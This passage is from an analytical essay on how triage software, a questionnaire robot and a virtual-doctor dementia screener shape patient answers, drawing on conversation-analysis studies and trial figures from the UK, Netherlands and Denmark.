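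All 48 calls ended with an ambulance that the patient probably didn't need, and Booker and colleagues had no comparison group. The same awkward question might also identify patients who really are about to collapse. Triage systems deliberately accept some unnecessary ambulances to avoid missing an emergency, so the study doesn't show whether a service should remove the question. It does give services good reason to test a version that asks about one event at a time.

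### Either/or questions about chest discomfort

Handlers also ask either/or questions of their own. When a man said his relative was shaking, the handler in Booker and colleagues' study asked whether it was like a fit or like being cold. He said she felt cold. The handler asked again, and he said it could be both and that he wasn't a medical person. His uncertainty about his relative, who had a urine infection, seemed to make the call more urgent.

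Erkelens, van Charldorp and colleagues (2021), in *Interactional implications of either/or-questions during telephone triage of callers with chest discomfort*, studied the same kind of question in 68 calls to six Dutch out-of-hours services. The callers had symptoms that might have meant a heart attack or unstable angina. Triage nurses used the Netherlands Triage Standard, a decision-support tool, but worded the questions themselves. Callers hesitated in their answers mainly when the nurse had designed the question badly or the caller had described the complaint vaguely, for example as "not feeling well".

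Erkelens and colleagues attribute the nurses' habit to the screen, which displays the key diagnostic options in a way that encourages nurses to read them out as a list. Software can therefore shape a conversation even when it doesn't script the wording. They recommend changing the display, offering fewer options, and asking an open question when the complaint is vague. An open question lets patients describe the discomfort in their own words, but the nurse then has to match that description to an option. If the nurse chooses wrongly, the patient has no chance to object, so the nurse should probably read the chosen option to the patient before entering it.

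### "Coffee grounds" and "a deathly colour"

Vomited blood that has been in the stomach often looks like used coffee grounds. The NHS Pathways question was whether there had been "dark brown or black vomit, like coffee-grounds", and the notes for handlers also compared it to soil. Alexander Davidson, 17, had four NHS 111 assessments in early 2018 before he died of complications of gallstone pancreatitis. The coroner warned in her *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Bower, 2019) that patients might not understand either comparison. She also found that Alexander had struggled with the medical terms and given inconsistent answers.

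The wording may not have changed the outcome in his case. According to the medical evidence, he was already unlikely to survive by the time he began vomiting, even with treatment.

NHS Digital (2019) replied that it had considered removing "coffee-grounds" in 2018 and decided against it. Cola, coffee or Guinness can also turn vomit dark, and only the texture points to blood, so a question about colour alone would send too many people for urgent care. That is a good clinical reason to ask about texture, but a teenager may never have seen coffee grounds, so a question about dark bits in the vomit might work better. NHS Digital said it would consider user research as part of a review of the stomach and bowel pathways.

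The coroner and NHS Digital also disagreed about whether handlers could reword questions. Bower wrote that they couldn't depart from the prescribed wording. NHS Digital said they could rephrase a question as long as they kept its clinical meaning, and that monthly audits checked how well they did it. The standards for those audits require handlers to pick up on "speech patterns and pauses or vague responses", so on paper NHS 111 already audits some of what conversation analysts study. To find out what happens in practice, an auditor could collect recordings of every call in which the coffee-grounds question comes up, note whether the handler reads it out or rephrases it, and compare what callers say next.

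A second coroner's report shows a stronger link between wording and harm. Roman Barr, aged 22, died of an asthma attack in December 2023. Following the script, the call handler asked his father whether Roman was "a deathly colour". *Roman Barr* (Lee, 2026) reports that the father didn't understand the question and explained that his son had a darker skin tone. Roman's lips were bluish, but nobody asked about them. Lee concluded that clearer wording would probably have led to a Category 1 response, with an ambulance expected within about ten minutes. Instead, his family were told that no ambulance would be free for hours. They drove him to hospital, and his heart stopped on the way.

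NHS England wrote in its April letter that the colour question was older than Pathways itself and that a 2020 review had already revised it with darker skin in mind. In June 2025 NHS England lowered the threshold for a Category 1 ambulance in asthma, and either an altered mental state or the appearance of shock is now enough. This helps a patient whose family can report confusion or agitation, but it doesn't make the colour question easier to understand.

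Some failures would not show up in a transcript. Three-year-old Theo Tuikubulau died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother had said in calls to 999 and 111 that his lips had turned a little blue and that he was fighting for every breath. *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026) reports that this information triggered a Category 1 response in MPDS but only Category 2 in NHS Pathways, which did not ask about blue skin or lips as a sign of ineffective breathing. If a mother says this and the handler understands her, a conversation analyst could find nothing wrong with the exchange. To find the fault, a clinician would have to check the program's rules, or somebody would have to run the same description through both programs.

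### Agreeing the outcome

In the last phase, the caller has to accept the program's recommendation. *Technology and Talk in Calls to NHS Direct* (Pooler, 2010) analysed 56 calls from 2003 and 2004 to the nurse-run helpline that preceded NHS 111. Callers regularly treated the recommendation as unwelcome. Nurses often hinted at a diagnosis while denying that they were giving one, since the software only recommends care.

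A caller may also want something the program doesn't offer. In one of Booker and colleagues' 48 calls, a professional carer had found a resident dead one morning before the GP surgery opened, and wanted somebody in authority to confirm the death. The handler told her to lay the woman flat on the floor and begin resuscitation. The carer said that she couldn't move the woman and that the woman was "definitely a hundred percent gone", but eventually complied.

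Callers who disagree with the advice can ignore it. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. Of the patients advised to look after themselves or seek primary care, 11% (about 290,000) went to an emergency department. Some may have become more ill after the call, and others may have failed to get an appointment. The linked records can't separate these patients from those who were never persuaded by the advice, but recordings of the last minute of a sample of calls might.

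### Nurses and doctors at the screen

Clinicians usually have more freedom to depart from the software than NHS 111 handlers do. In Pooler's calls, nurses regularly changed the program's prompted questions, which "cushioned" the system for callers and built rapport. In *The impact of using computer decision-support software in primary care*, Murdoch, Barnes and colleagues (2015) analysed 22 recorded triage calls, with video of the nurse's screen for ten of them. The nurses had to follow what the patient was saying and also record it accurately in the software, and the two tasks sometimes conflicted. With audio alone, an auditor would have to guess whether a silent nurse was thinking, typing or looking for the right box.

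The same group had compared 51 calls in 2014, some handled by these nurses and others by doctors. The calls were about equally long, but doctors asked five or six questions per call and nurses asked nearly fifteen. The nurses often phrased their questions as statements for the patient to confirm, usually that nothing was wrong. This is efficient but, like a doctor's "anything else?", it makes it harder for patients to report a problem.

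These recordings came from practices in ESTEEM, a large English trial of telephone triage, so transcripts and outcome figures exist for the same system. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage* (Campbell, Britten and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. Patients who asked for a same-day appointment got a call back from a GP, a call back from a nurse using Odyssey software, or their practice's usual care. The researchers randomised whole practices and counted each patient's healthcare contacts over the next four weeks. In the 2014 results, patients had about a third more contacts under GP triage than under usual care, and about half more under nurse triage, at similar cost.

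The GPs had no decision-support software, so the software can't explain most of that increase. The remaining gap between nurses and GPs could come from the fifteen questions, but nurses may also have needed to pass more patients on to a doctor. A fourth group, of nurses without the software, would have helped separate the two explanations.

For *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage* (2025), Sexton, Dale and colleagues interviewed 18 patients and carers in England, where a handler without clinical training assesses callers before a clinician rings back, and seven in Northern Ireland, where a clinician does the whole assessment. People often found the handlers rigid. One man compared the experience to talking to a computer and imitated the typing with "tap, tap, tap". They described clinicians as more natural, and another man praised a nurse for leaving silences that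 he could fill. Because the clinicians used decision-support software too, these interviews suggest that patients mind less about the program than about whether the person using it can leave the script, though they may also just have preferred talking to a nurse.

### Under-triage and over-triage in Denmark

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compares triage accuracy with and without software in two Danish regions. Twenty-four doctors listened to recordings of 1,294 randomly selected out-of-hours calls and judged them. Under-triage means recommending less care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more.

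| Who answered | Calls | Under-triage | Over-triage | Either error | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPs without software | 423 | 7.3% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 2 min 57 s |
| Nurses with software | 430 | 3.7% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 4 min 44 s |
| Doctors of other specialties, software optional | 441 | 6.1% | 8.2% | 14.3% | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses using software made about as many errors as GPs, but theirs were more often on the side of caution. Per 1,000 calls, they under-triaged 36 fewer patients and over-triaged 48 more, and they spent about 30 extra hours on the phone. A health service might well accept this trade-off, since a missed emergency is worse than a wasted appointment. The assessors also rated the nurses better than the GPs at identifying the problem and asking the essential questions, although someone who had read only the transcripts of either/or questions might have expected the opposite.

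The comparison can't isolate the effect of the software, because the nurses and the GPs worked in different regions under different organisations. The assessors slightly favoured doctors with backgrounds like their own, but Graversen and colleagues corrected for this. A bigger limitation for an audit of talk is that they excluded calls with language difficulties or poor sound, and calls from people who weren't with the patient. Misunderstanding is probably most common in those calls, so the figures describe the easier calls.

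A high score for a call doesn't guarantee a correct result either. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* examines 31 calls to the same Copenhagen helpline about 19 patients whose urgency may have been rated too low. Assessors rated 21 of the calls as acceptable. The study links under-triage to patients who describe their symptoms in unusual ways. In one case, a husband rang about abdominal pain in his 75-year-old wife, who was having a heart attack. The three calls in her case scored 77%, 75% and 95%. Even a close reading of the third call might find little to criticise in the conversation, so an auditor also needs the hospital diagnosis.

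### Triage without a human handler

*NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NHS plans to use AI in its app to direct some patients to GPs, pharmacies or emergency departments without a call handler, reaching 200,000 people in the first year. Health leaders have questioned the evidence for it. A call handler can hear several false starts before a "yes" and check the answer. The app would record the same "yes" whether the patient hesitated or was certain, unless the developers record response times or let patients say they aren't sure.

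Researchers have also begun to use conversation analysis to test AI in the handler's role. *DispatchMAS* (2026) describes a simulated emergency service in which one AI agent plays the dispatcher and another plays the caller. Some of its scoring criteria come from conversation analysts' work on emergency and helpline calls. The criteria include whether the dispatcher explains why it is asking scripted questions and whether it takes account of what the caller could know. In some simulations, the researchers instructed the caller to resist questions, play a bystander with little information, or begin with a vague description.

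Those are the right difficulties to test, and a simulation can repeat them thousands of times without endangering anyone. But a simulated caller has only the difficulties that someone thought to give it. The people who approved "a deathly colour" presumably didn't expect it to confuse a father whose son was struggling to breathe, and a simulated caller built on the same assumptions might answer the question easily. Developers could reduce that risk by basing the caller's difficulties on recordings of real calls, including the calls with language problems that the Danish researchers had to leave out.

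## A robot that interviews older patients about their health

In studies published in 2019 and 2020, Dutch researchers had a robot ask older people fixed questions about their health. Unlike a nurse, who can rephrase a question when someone hesitates, the robot could do little except wait for an answer it recognised. The trials nevertheless had good figures for completion, agreement and satisfaction. Conversation analysts later studied videos of such interviews, probably from one of the same trials, and found that people often struggled to get an answer accepted and sometimes gave a different one instead. The technology is now dated, but this is one of the few cases where outcome figures can be compared with a close study of the talk.

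The participants in most of this work were older volunteers living at home. Only the 2020 trial took place during real clinic appointments.

### How the robot took an answer

Pepper is a humanoid robot, 1.21 metres tall, with a screen on its chest. Researchers at Radboud university medical center in Nijmegen programmed it to ask questions from patient-reported outcome measures, questionnaires that record patients' own view of their health without a clinician's interpretation. The screen showed the permitted answers to most questions.

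Documentation from Maxtronics describes Pepper's speech module as recognising predefined words or phrases. If someone replied "quite bad, mostly at night" to a question whose options ran from "none" to "extreme", the software couldn't match the reply to an option, however clearly they spoke. The robot also couldn't listen while it was talking, so it missed early answers.

In *A Feasibility Study of a Social Robot Collecting Patient Reported Outcome Measurements*, Boumans, van Meulen and colleagues (2019) tried the robot with 31 people over 70. Each answered 15 questions from the robot and the same 15 from a person, about two weeks apart. The researchers filmed both interviews and counted how often participants departed from the script.

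| What the participant did | With the robot | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answered too early | 83 | 19 |
| Had to repeat an answer more loudly | 26 | not reported |
| Gave a short answer that was not on the list | 11 | 32 |
| Gave a long, explanatory answer | not reported | 51 |
| Other, such as a joke or a request to clarify | 42 | 4 |
| Total | 162 | 106 |

The robot interviews had about one departure for every three questions. The researcher in the room also had to step in 55 times, most often because the participant couldn't state their date of birth in a form the robot would accept.

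The kind of departure matters more than the totals. People explained themselves to the human interviewer, but with the robot they mostly had trouble with timing and volume. The explanations may have contained something useful to a clinician. However, the human interviewer then had to decide which option fitted, so the answers they recorded weren't a perfect standard either.

### The crossover trial

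The main trial was larger and used a much longer questionnaire. Radboudumc (2019) reports that 42 older people living at home, with a mean age of 77, answered the same 52 questions from the robot and from a nurse, two weeks apart. In this crossover trial, each participant served as their own comparison. The robot completed 39 of its 42 interviews (93%) without help.

The answers produced scores for frailty, well-being and resilience, which the researchers compared using two statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two sets of categories match than they would by chance. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people rather than differences between one person's two interviews. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

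| Score | Kappa | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Well-being | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Resilience | 0.45 | 0.66 |

These kappas are moderate to substantial by the usual labels. Participants also rated the interviews in questionnaires and, according to Radboudumc, were positive about the robot. In the smaller feasibility study, participants scored the robot's usability at 80.1 out of 100 and the human interviewer's at 84.0, a difference that was not significant. However, they had volunteered to meet a robot, and most had a college or university degree.

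The robot took 16.6 minutes on average and the nurse 14.9 (p = 0.19). The nurse's times varied so much (a standard deviation of 8.5 minutes, against 1.5 for the robot) that the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a minute or two. The robot was also slower on average in the feasibility study and in the 2020 trial. The extra time may not matter to a clinic, since a nurse who isn't needed in the room can do other work.

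### The trial in two memory clinics

*Quality of Care Perceived by Older Patients and Caregivers* (Boumans, 2020) reports a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether something new is worse than current practice by more than a margin chosen in advance. Patients at two Dutch outpatient memory clinics answered a 36-item questionnaire given by either the robot Pepper or their nurse or doctor. Staff did the rest of the appointment in both groups. Of the 75 patients analysed, 21 had a diagnosis of dementia.

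Patients then rated their care on ten questions, each scored from 1 to 10. The mean was 9.27 with the robot and 9.00 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.04 to 0.58, which ruled out a drop of one point, the trial's margin. Ratings by accompanying relatives and friends were also similar in the two groups.

But the ten questions were about the clinic and its staff, so a patient who found Pepper exasperating could still have given the nurse a 10. Patients in the robot group rated their nurse or doctor higher for listening and for having enough time, perhaps because staff who didn't have to ask 36 routine questions could pay more attention during the rest of the appointment. The robot also scored well on separate questions about it, but those scores can't show whether it recorded the right answers. Boumans acknowledges that the study couldn't compare accuracy because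 each patient was interviewed only once.

Observers in the room noted that patients at first answered before the robot had finished, although it had told them to wait for a blue bar on the screen. Most learned to wait after three or four questions. The person accompanying the patient helped with 10% of questions. One patient spoke a dialect that the robot couldn't recognise, so the caregiver answered instead. Two patients dropped out after randomisation, one because cognitive problems made the robot interview impossible and the other because she decided after nine questions that she didn't like the robot. Adding two patients to the robot group and assigning them very low ratings didn't change the result.

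In the human interviews, staff regularly skipped questions because they already knew the answer or thought it inappropriate to ask. Pepper asked every question every time, which is an advantage for a dataset, although a patient may prefer a nurse who remembers what they said last time.

### What the recordings of the interviews contain

Stommel, de Rijk and Boumans (2022), in *Pepper, what do you mean?*, analysed 36 videos of older people completing a long health survey with Pepper. This is the most critical study of such interviews, and Boumans had designed and programmed the robot's interview for the 2020 trial. The researchers found frequent miscommunication. Most of the conversational repair concerned the robot's apparent failure to hear, and participants responded by repeating or rephrasing their answers. Sometimes one failed attempt led to another, and the participant eventually offered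 what Stommel and colleagues call a "second best answer", which they interpret as a way to avoid further repair and keep the interview moving.

Participants had few clues about what had gone wrong. *He is looking at you*, a thesis on Pepper's non-verbal behaviour during health interviews, examines the first part of each interview, when the nurse giving instructions was still in the room. When trouble arose, participants and nurses used only the robot's nodding and gaze to work out the cause. The nurse sometimes warned participants that the robot might look the wrong way, or told them that this would stop once she had left. But when the robot doesn't react, its gaze doesn't show whether an answer was too early, too quiet or missing from the list.

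This invented example uses the five options for pain in the 2020 questionnaire: none, a little, moderate, severe and extreme. The patient has severe pain at night and much less during the day.

| Step | What happens | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot asks how much pain she has. She says it is dreadful at night. | Nothing, because the phrase is not on the list |
| 2 | The robot does not react. She assumes it hasn't heard and says the same thing louder. | Nothing |
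| 3 | She reads the options on the screen and says "severe", but too quietly. | Nothing |
| 4 | She says "severe" again, just as the robot starts to repeat the question. | Nothing |
| 5 | She tries "moderate". | Moderate |
| 6 | The robot repeats "moderate" and shows it on the screen. She says nothing, and the next question begins. | Moderate |

Her first four attempts fail because of three different faults, which all look the same to her. By step 5 she may suspect that the robot won't accept "severe". "Moderate" could describe an average of her days and nights, so it isn't exactly false, but she would not have given that answer if "severe" had worked the first time.

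She could object at step 6, but she would have to reopen a question that has already taken five attempts, with no reason to expect the sixth to go better. Her silence looks like agreement with "moderate", but she may just want to move on.

The dataset then contains the word "moderate", just as it would for someone who chose it immediately. In the feasibility study, the researchers compared the stored answers with what participants said on the video and found two errors in 465, a reliability of 99.6%. This answer would also count as correct, because the patient did say "moderate". The interview also counts as completed without help, and giving in at step 5 makes it shorter than if she had kept trying, so a second-best answer improves the figures that a service would use to judge the robot.

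### Which trial the recordings come from

The abstract of the repair study describes its 36 videos only as an existing dataset, so any link to a particular trial has to be inferred by comparing figures. The feasibility study had only 31 participants and a short survey of 15 questions. Another Dutch study, *A Social Robot for Autonomous Health Data Acquisition Among Hospitalized Patients*, had 35 participants with a mean age of 64. The 2020 trial is a closer match, with 37 patients in its robot group, but some of its patients were as young as 60 and its observers took notes on forms, whereas Mlynář and colleagues' review describes robot health interviews with people over 70, recorded during an experimental trial.

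The crossover trial fits best as the source of the 36 usable videos, because its survey was the longest and its 42 participants could easily have produced that many. This is an inference. If it is right, the analysis of the conversations leaves out six of the trial's participants.

### Whether good agreement makes the substitutions harmless

If the videos come from the crossover trial, the second-best answers probably had little effect on total scores, because the same people gave similar answers to a nurse. Had their answers to the robot and the nurse often been far apart, the ICC for well-being would probably not have reached 0.86.

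The frailty index in the 2020 trial is the sum of the values of a patient's answers divided by the number of questions answered. If the five pain options are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, replacing "severe" with "moderate" lowers a 36-question index by 0.25/36, or about 0.007. Patients count as frail from 0.20 upwards and the average in the trial was 0.26, so one such substitution would leave most patients in the same category. Five substitutions of the same size and direction would lower the index by about 0.035, enough to move a patient from 0.22 to 0.185, below the threshold for frailty.

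Agreement on total scores is much weaker evidence about single answers. In the feasibility study, participants' ratings of their general health correlated at 0.91 between the robot and the human interviewer, yet only 74% gave the same answer both times. A correlation can be high even when a quarter of the answers differ, if most of the differences are small. Some people had probably changed their minds in two weeks, but the study had no comparison group interviewed twice by the same person to show how many. On yes/no questions about shopping and preparing meals, 97% of answers matched, but answers are more likely to match when there are only two options.

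Agreement could also be high even if the answers were imprecise, because the nurse used the same answer options. Someone whose pain varies between day and night might settle for "moderate" with both interviewers.

The substitutions therefore probably did little harm to group averages, but they could have mattered to individual patients if a clinician relied on one answer, for example about pain. In the 2020 trial, the nurse or doctor discussed the robot's report with the patient during the same appointment, which gave them a chance to correct wrong answers. A service that sent the answers straight to a file would lose that chance.

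Researchers could test this if the videos and the nurse's answers belong to the same people. Thirty-six interviews of 52 questions contain up to 1,872 answers. For each answer that followed a failed attempt, a coder could compare what the participant first tried to say with what the robot stored, and check which matched the nurse's record. If the first attempts matched more often than the stored answers did, the robot's trouble with speech had distorted the data.

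### What better speech technology changes

Newer speech recognition can transcribe an answer that isn't on a list, and a language model can classify "dreadful at night" as closer to "severe" than to "moderate". Letting people interrupt the robot would deal with the most common problem in the feasibility study. Boumans noted in 2020 that the technology for speaking and listening at the same time already existed, but that this robot didn't have it. With these changes, the robot would probably accept an answer from the patient in the example at step 1.

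The questionnaire would still allow only one of five words as an answer. If a patient's pain is severe at night and mild by day, a language model could pick one of those words without the patient noticing. A wrong choice might then be harder to find in the recording than Pepper's failures were, since the patient would have no reason to repeat anything. The model could read its choice back and ask the patient to confirm it, but a tired patient on question 40 may still say yes just to move on.

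Developers can make such answers easier to find by storing the patient's first words and the number of attempts with the final option. A clinician who saw "moderate" next to "dreadful at night" would know to ask about nights.

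## A virtual doctor that questions patients in a memory clinic

The Dutch researchers needed Pepper to record what patients answered. At a memory clinic in Sheffield, researchers have instead studied how patients answer, because that can help with diagnosis. They found signs of dementia in transcripts of patients talking to neurologists, then had a talking head on a screen ask similar questions. All the studies include real patients, but the later ones mostly compare them with healthy volunteers.

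### Signs in the neurologists' interviews

A memory clinic has to distinguish between two groups of people who say they are forgetting things. Some have a neurodegenerative dementia, a progressive brain disease such as Alzheimer's. Others have functional memory disorder, which causes real and distressing lapses, often alongside anxiety or low mood, but doesn't progress. In some UK clinics, up to half of referred patients have the functional disorder.

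*Towards diagnostic conversational profiles of patients presenting with dementia or functional memory disorders* (Elsey, Drew and colleagues, 2015) compared filmed first appointments of 11 patients with dementia and 15 with functional memory disorder. The neurologists followed a loose guide that encouraged open questions and requests for examples.

| Sign | Functional memory disorder | Dementia |
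|---|---|---|
| Bringing a companion | 6 of 15 patients | 10 of 11 patients |
| Who is most concerned, where the neurologist asked | The patient, in 9 of 9 cases | The companion, in 4 of 5 cases |
| Describing a recent memory failure | 11 of 12 gave a detailed, particular event | Most could not, and a few named a routine problem ("it's daily") |
| Questions with several parts | Patients dealt with each part | Patients often answered one part and lost the rest |
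| Saying "I don't know" | 4 times in all | 29 times in all |
| Turning to the companion for an answer | 4 times in all | 16 times in all |
| Volunteering extra detail | Very common | Rare |

One patient with functional memory disorder described forgetting the word "economy" the day before. The patient remembered walking with friends and talking about Italy, and that the friends had waited and said "And?" Recalling the lapse in that much detail shows a good memory. When a neurologist asked a patient with dementia for a recent example of memory problems, the patient said "um" and turned to a companion. After 2.8 seconds, the companion mentioned that the patient had lost their sense of direction in the car.

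Some of these counts depend on whether patients had the chance to show the behaviour. For example, only patients who had brought someone could turn to them. The difference in turning to a companion was not statistically significant (p = 0.103), but the difference in saying "I don't know" was (p < 0.004). The analysts also knew every patient's diagnosis while looking for signs, so they could have settled on patterns that happened to fit these patients.

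Reuber, Blackburn and colleagues (2018) dealt with that problem by turning the signs into a score in *An interactional profile to assist the differential diagnosis of neurodegenerative and functional memory disorders*. An analyst rates nine features of the conversation, plus five more if the patient has a companion. Each feature scores +1 if it suggests dementia, −1 if it suggests a functional memory disorder and 0 if the analyst can't tell. On 30 recordings, the best cut-off for the first nine features identified 13 of 15 patients with neurodegenerative disease (sensitivity 86.7%) and wrongly flagged none of the other 15 (specificity 100%).

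Those figures probably overstate the accuracy, since the researchers chose the cut-off using recordings they had already studied. A better test used ten new patients and two analysts who didn't know the diagnoses. One analyst classified all ten correctly and the other nine. Ten out of ten is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%, but it is good evidence that the signs weren't just picked out in hindsight. The analysts agreed on the rating for a given feature only 71% of the time, so the total score seems to classify patients well despite a fair amount of disagreement about individual features.

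The patients were also easier to tell apart than those in a typical clinic. Reuber and colleagues left out people with depression, people without dementia whose memory problems came from poor blood supply to the brain, and anyone whose diagnosis stayed uncertain. The neurodegenerative group averaged 20.4 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, against 28.2 for the functional group, so many of the neurodegenerative patients were well past the earliest stage.

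### The talking head

Conversation analysts are too few and too slow to score every patient, so the team set out to automate the interview as well as the scoring. Mirheidari, Blackburn and colleagues presented the first version in *An Avatar-Based System for Identifying Individuals Likely to Develop Dementia* (2017). A computer-generated head on a laptop asked 12 recorded questions. It blinked and moved its mouth in time with the recording, but it didn't respond to anything the patient said. The patient pressed a button to hear the next question.

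In *Developing an Intelligent Virtual Agent (IVA) to stratify people with cognitive complaints*, Traci Walker, Christensen and colleagues (2020) examined whether patients answered the virtual doctor as they would a human doctor. They compared 10 patients who had talked to the virtual doctor with 12 others who had talked to a neurologist. Half of each group had dementia or a condition likely to lead to it, and half had functional memory disorder. They analysed one question, about the patient's memory problems.

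The neurologists rarely used the same wording when they asked patients for examples of memory failure. The only wording they repeated was "can you tell me the last time your memory let you down", which they used twice. They adapted the question to what the patient had already said. One patient had described going upstairs and forgetting why, so the doctor asked for "significant" examples that might have been upsetting or embarrassing. Another patient gave so many examples unprompted that the doctor never asked, and asking would have sounded as if he hadn't been listening.

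The virtual doctor always said "Tell me, what problems have you had with your memory", so patients' answers were more alike. Nearly all contained a form of "forget" or "remember", whatever the diagnosis. One patient scolded the virtual doctor for ignoring earlier answers.

The sign that remained was how much detail patients gave in their answers. Patients with functional memory disorder typically went on to describe a particular recent event, while those with neurodegenerative disease said little more than that they forgot things. Not everyone fitted this pattern, and one man with the functional disorder answered only "erm (0.4) I lose words".

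His answer is a good one, because the head had asked what problems he had, not about the last time one happened. The neurologists usually ask for an event, so a patient who replies "it's daily" has failed to supply one. A general reply to the head is much weaker evidence of dementia, because its question doesn't call for an event. Walker and colleagues treat the two questions as interchangeable. They may well be for most patients, but ten patients are too few to show it, and nobody answered both versions.

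### What a pause means without a listener

Several of the other signs appear only when a second person is present. If the patient who said "um" and turned to a companion had been alone with the talking head, nobody would have stepped in after 2.8 seconds. The recording might contain a long silence, a vague answer or the click of the button, but it would not contain the patient's turn towards the companion or the companion's story about the car.

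In one of the neurologists' interviews, a husband started answering for his wife after only 0.7 seconds, so the length of that pause depended on him as much as on her. With the talking head, only the patient can end a silence, which makes pauses easier to compare between patients. But a patient may also pause because they are waiting for an encouraging "mm hm" that never comes, or looking for the button.

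If a neurologist asks about reading, writing and spelling and the patient talks only about reading, the neurologist will ask again about the other two. The transcript then shows what the patient left out and whether a reminder helped. The talking head moves on when the patient presses the button, even if part of the question is unanswered. In a later version, patients could press another button to hear a question again, which would help someone who had forgotten the second half. An auditor would need a log of button presses to know who had replayed a question.

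### Answer length, speech rate and pausing

Later studies measured the speech itself. In *Characterising spoken responses to an intelligent virtual agent by persons with mild cognitive impairment*, Walker, Morris and colleagues (2021) recorded eight people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves everyday life largely intact but sometimes leads to dementia. They compared them with 14 healthy members of a society for retired people. Everyone answered four questions from the talking head, two about recent events and two about their school and working life.

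Eight of the 12 measures differed between the groups. People with mild cognitive impairment spoke for less time, in shorter stretches and in fewer words. They paused longer and more often, and took longer to start speaking. Their speaking rate was not significantly different, which makes sense if they were searching for memories rather than having trouble physically producing speech.

Seven measures differed on questions about recent events and only three on questions about the distant past. The researchers suggest that recent-memory questions may be more useful, because early disease affects recent memory first. Their figures support this for pauses but not for the amount of speech, because the median healthy volunteer spoke about 35 seconds longer than the median patient on both kinds of question.

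Walker, Pevy, O'Malley and their co-authors repeated the exercise in *Speech patterns in responses to questions asked by an intelligent virtual agent* (2024) with 31 people with mild cognitive impairment, seven with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy volunteers. The share of the answers taken up by pauses was highest in the Alzheimer's group and lowest among the volunteers. Only the Alzheimer's group spoke more slowly, and this finding is tentative because the group had just seven people.

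Pausing therefore looks like a fairly reliable difference between patients and healthy people when the virtual doctor asks the questions. But a GP needs help with people who are worried about their memory, rather than with healthy retired volunteers. Many of these people have functional memory disorder, and some anxious patients may also give short, halting answers to a face that doesn't react.

### An accurate classifier and a changed conversation

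A classifier, a program that sorts recordings into diagnostic groups, may work without the conversational signs. In *A new diagnostic approach for the identification of patients with neurodegenerative cognitive complaints*, Al-Hameed, Benaissa and colleagues (2019) reused 30 of the neurologists' interviews. They gave classifiers 51 measures of how the patients' own turns sounded, such as pause length and voice quality, but not the words, the questions or the companions' speech. On average, the classifiers sorted 96.2% of cases correctly.

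There were more measures than patients, so some of that accuracy may be luck, and the two groups were already far apart on ordinary cognitive tests. Accuracy is also an outcome metric for the diagnosis, so auditors can't use it to tell whether the interview worked as a conversation. A classifier could be just as accurate on interviews in which patients gave up on questions, misunderstood them or never got to mention what worried them most.

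In the same recordings, patients with functional memory disorder did 63% of the talking, and patients with neurodegenerative disease did 32%. Companions and neurologists did the rest, often giving information that the patient could not. A virtual doctor that asks patients 12 fixed questions can't collect a husband's account of when his wife began having problems at work.

The virtual doctor can still be a valid test without holding a real conversation. If researchers train and check a classifier on recordings of patients talking to it, with the right patients in the comparison group, the classifier can learn whichever signs are reliable in that setting, even if they mean something different when a patient talks to a neurologist. Fixed questions also help because a doctor who senses a problem may simplify a question without noticing and so hide the problem from the transcript.

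The change of meaning matters if a service applies the human score to the machine's recordings or uses the signs to explain a result. Elsey and colleagues suggest that doctors could reassure patients by pointing to how much detail they gave, as do Reuber and colleagues. *Functional Cognitive Disorder*, a recent review that uses a newer name for such problems, still lists long, detailed accounts among the helpful signs. That advice is based on conversations with people, so a short answer to the talking head shouldn't alarm anyone until researchers know how patients with functional memory disorder usually answer it.

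Researchers could compare the virtual doctor with a neurologist by having the same patients talk to both, in random order, and asking analysts who don't know the diagnoses to score the recordings. They could also randomise the virtual doctor's wording, as Heritage and colleagues did with "something else", to see whether asking about the last memory failure separates the diagnostic groups better than asking about problems. A service would have to repeat the check after changing the virtual doctor, because a version that nodded or said "go on" might lengthen everybody's answers and make an old cut-off for pausing wrong.

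### CognoSpeak and CognoMemory

The system has since become CognoSpeak, which people can use online at home, according to the University of Sheffield's *Using AI and speech technology to transform the detection of neurological conditions*. Users choose one of four on-screen characters, which also give standard tests such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute. According to the project's own page, *CcHAT*, CognoSpeak is now the name for a family of speech tools, and the dementia tool is called CognoMemory.

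In *CognoSpeak*, Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) reported results for 126 people, the only ones among more than 1,600 with manual transcripts. Half were healthy volunteers, 51 had mild cognitive impairment and 12 had dementia. The best classifier, which applied a language model to the words, reached an F1 score of 0.873. F1 combines the share of impaired people a system identifies with the share of people it flags who are actually impaired, and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only sound reached at most 0.743, on recordings of people describing a picture. These results are far less impressive than the 96.2% from the neurologists' interviews, perhaps because most of these patients were less ill.

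The volunteers were about ten years younger than the patients, which may have helped the classifier. One question is how old people were when they left school. The school-leaving age in England rose from 15 to 16 in 1972, so someone who says "I left at fifteen" is also giving a clue to their age.

Fewer than 6% of users needed help, and nearly 96% were positive or neutral about the on-screen character. These figures are encouraging, but the neutral group could include people who found the character odd and continued anyway.

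The newest results are in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, October 2026). CognoMemory now asks 14 questions in a fixed order. Many of the 720 people whose recordings trained the classifiers had reported their own diagnoses, which could be out of date or wrong. The researchers replaced doubtful diagnoses with labels based mainly on memory test scores, then tested the classifiers on 150 other people with clinically confirmed diagnoses. When the classifiers used all the questions, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for separating impaired from healthy people, and from 0.60 to 0.68 for separating dementia, mild cognitive impairment and good health.

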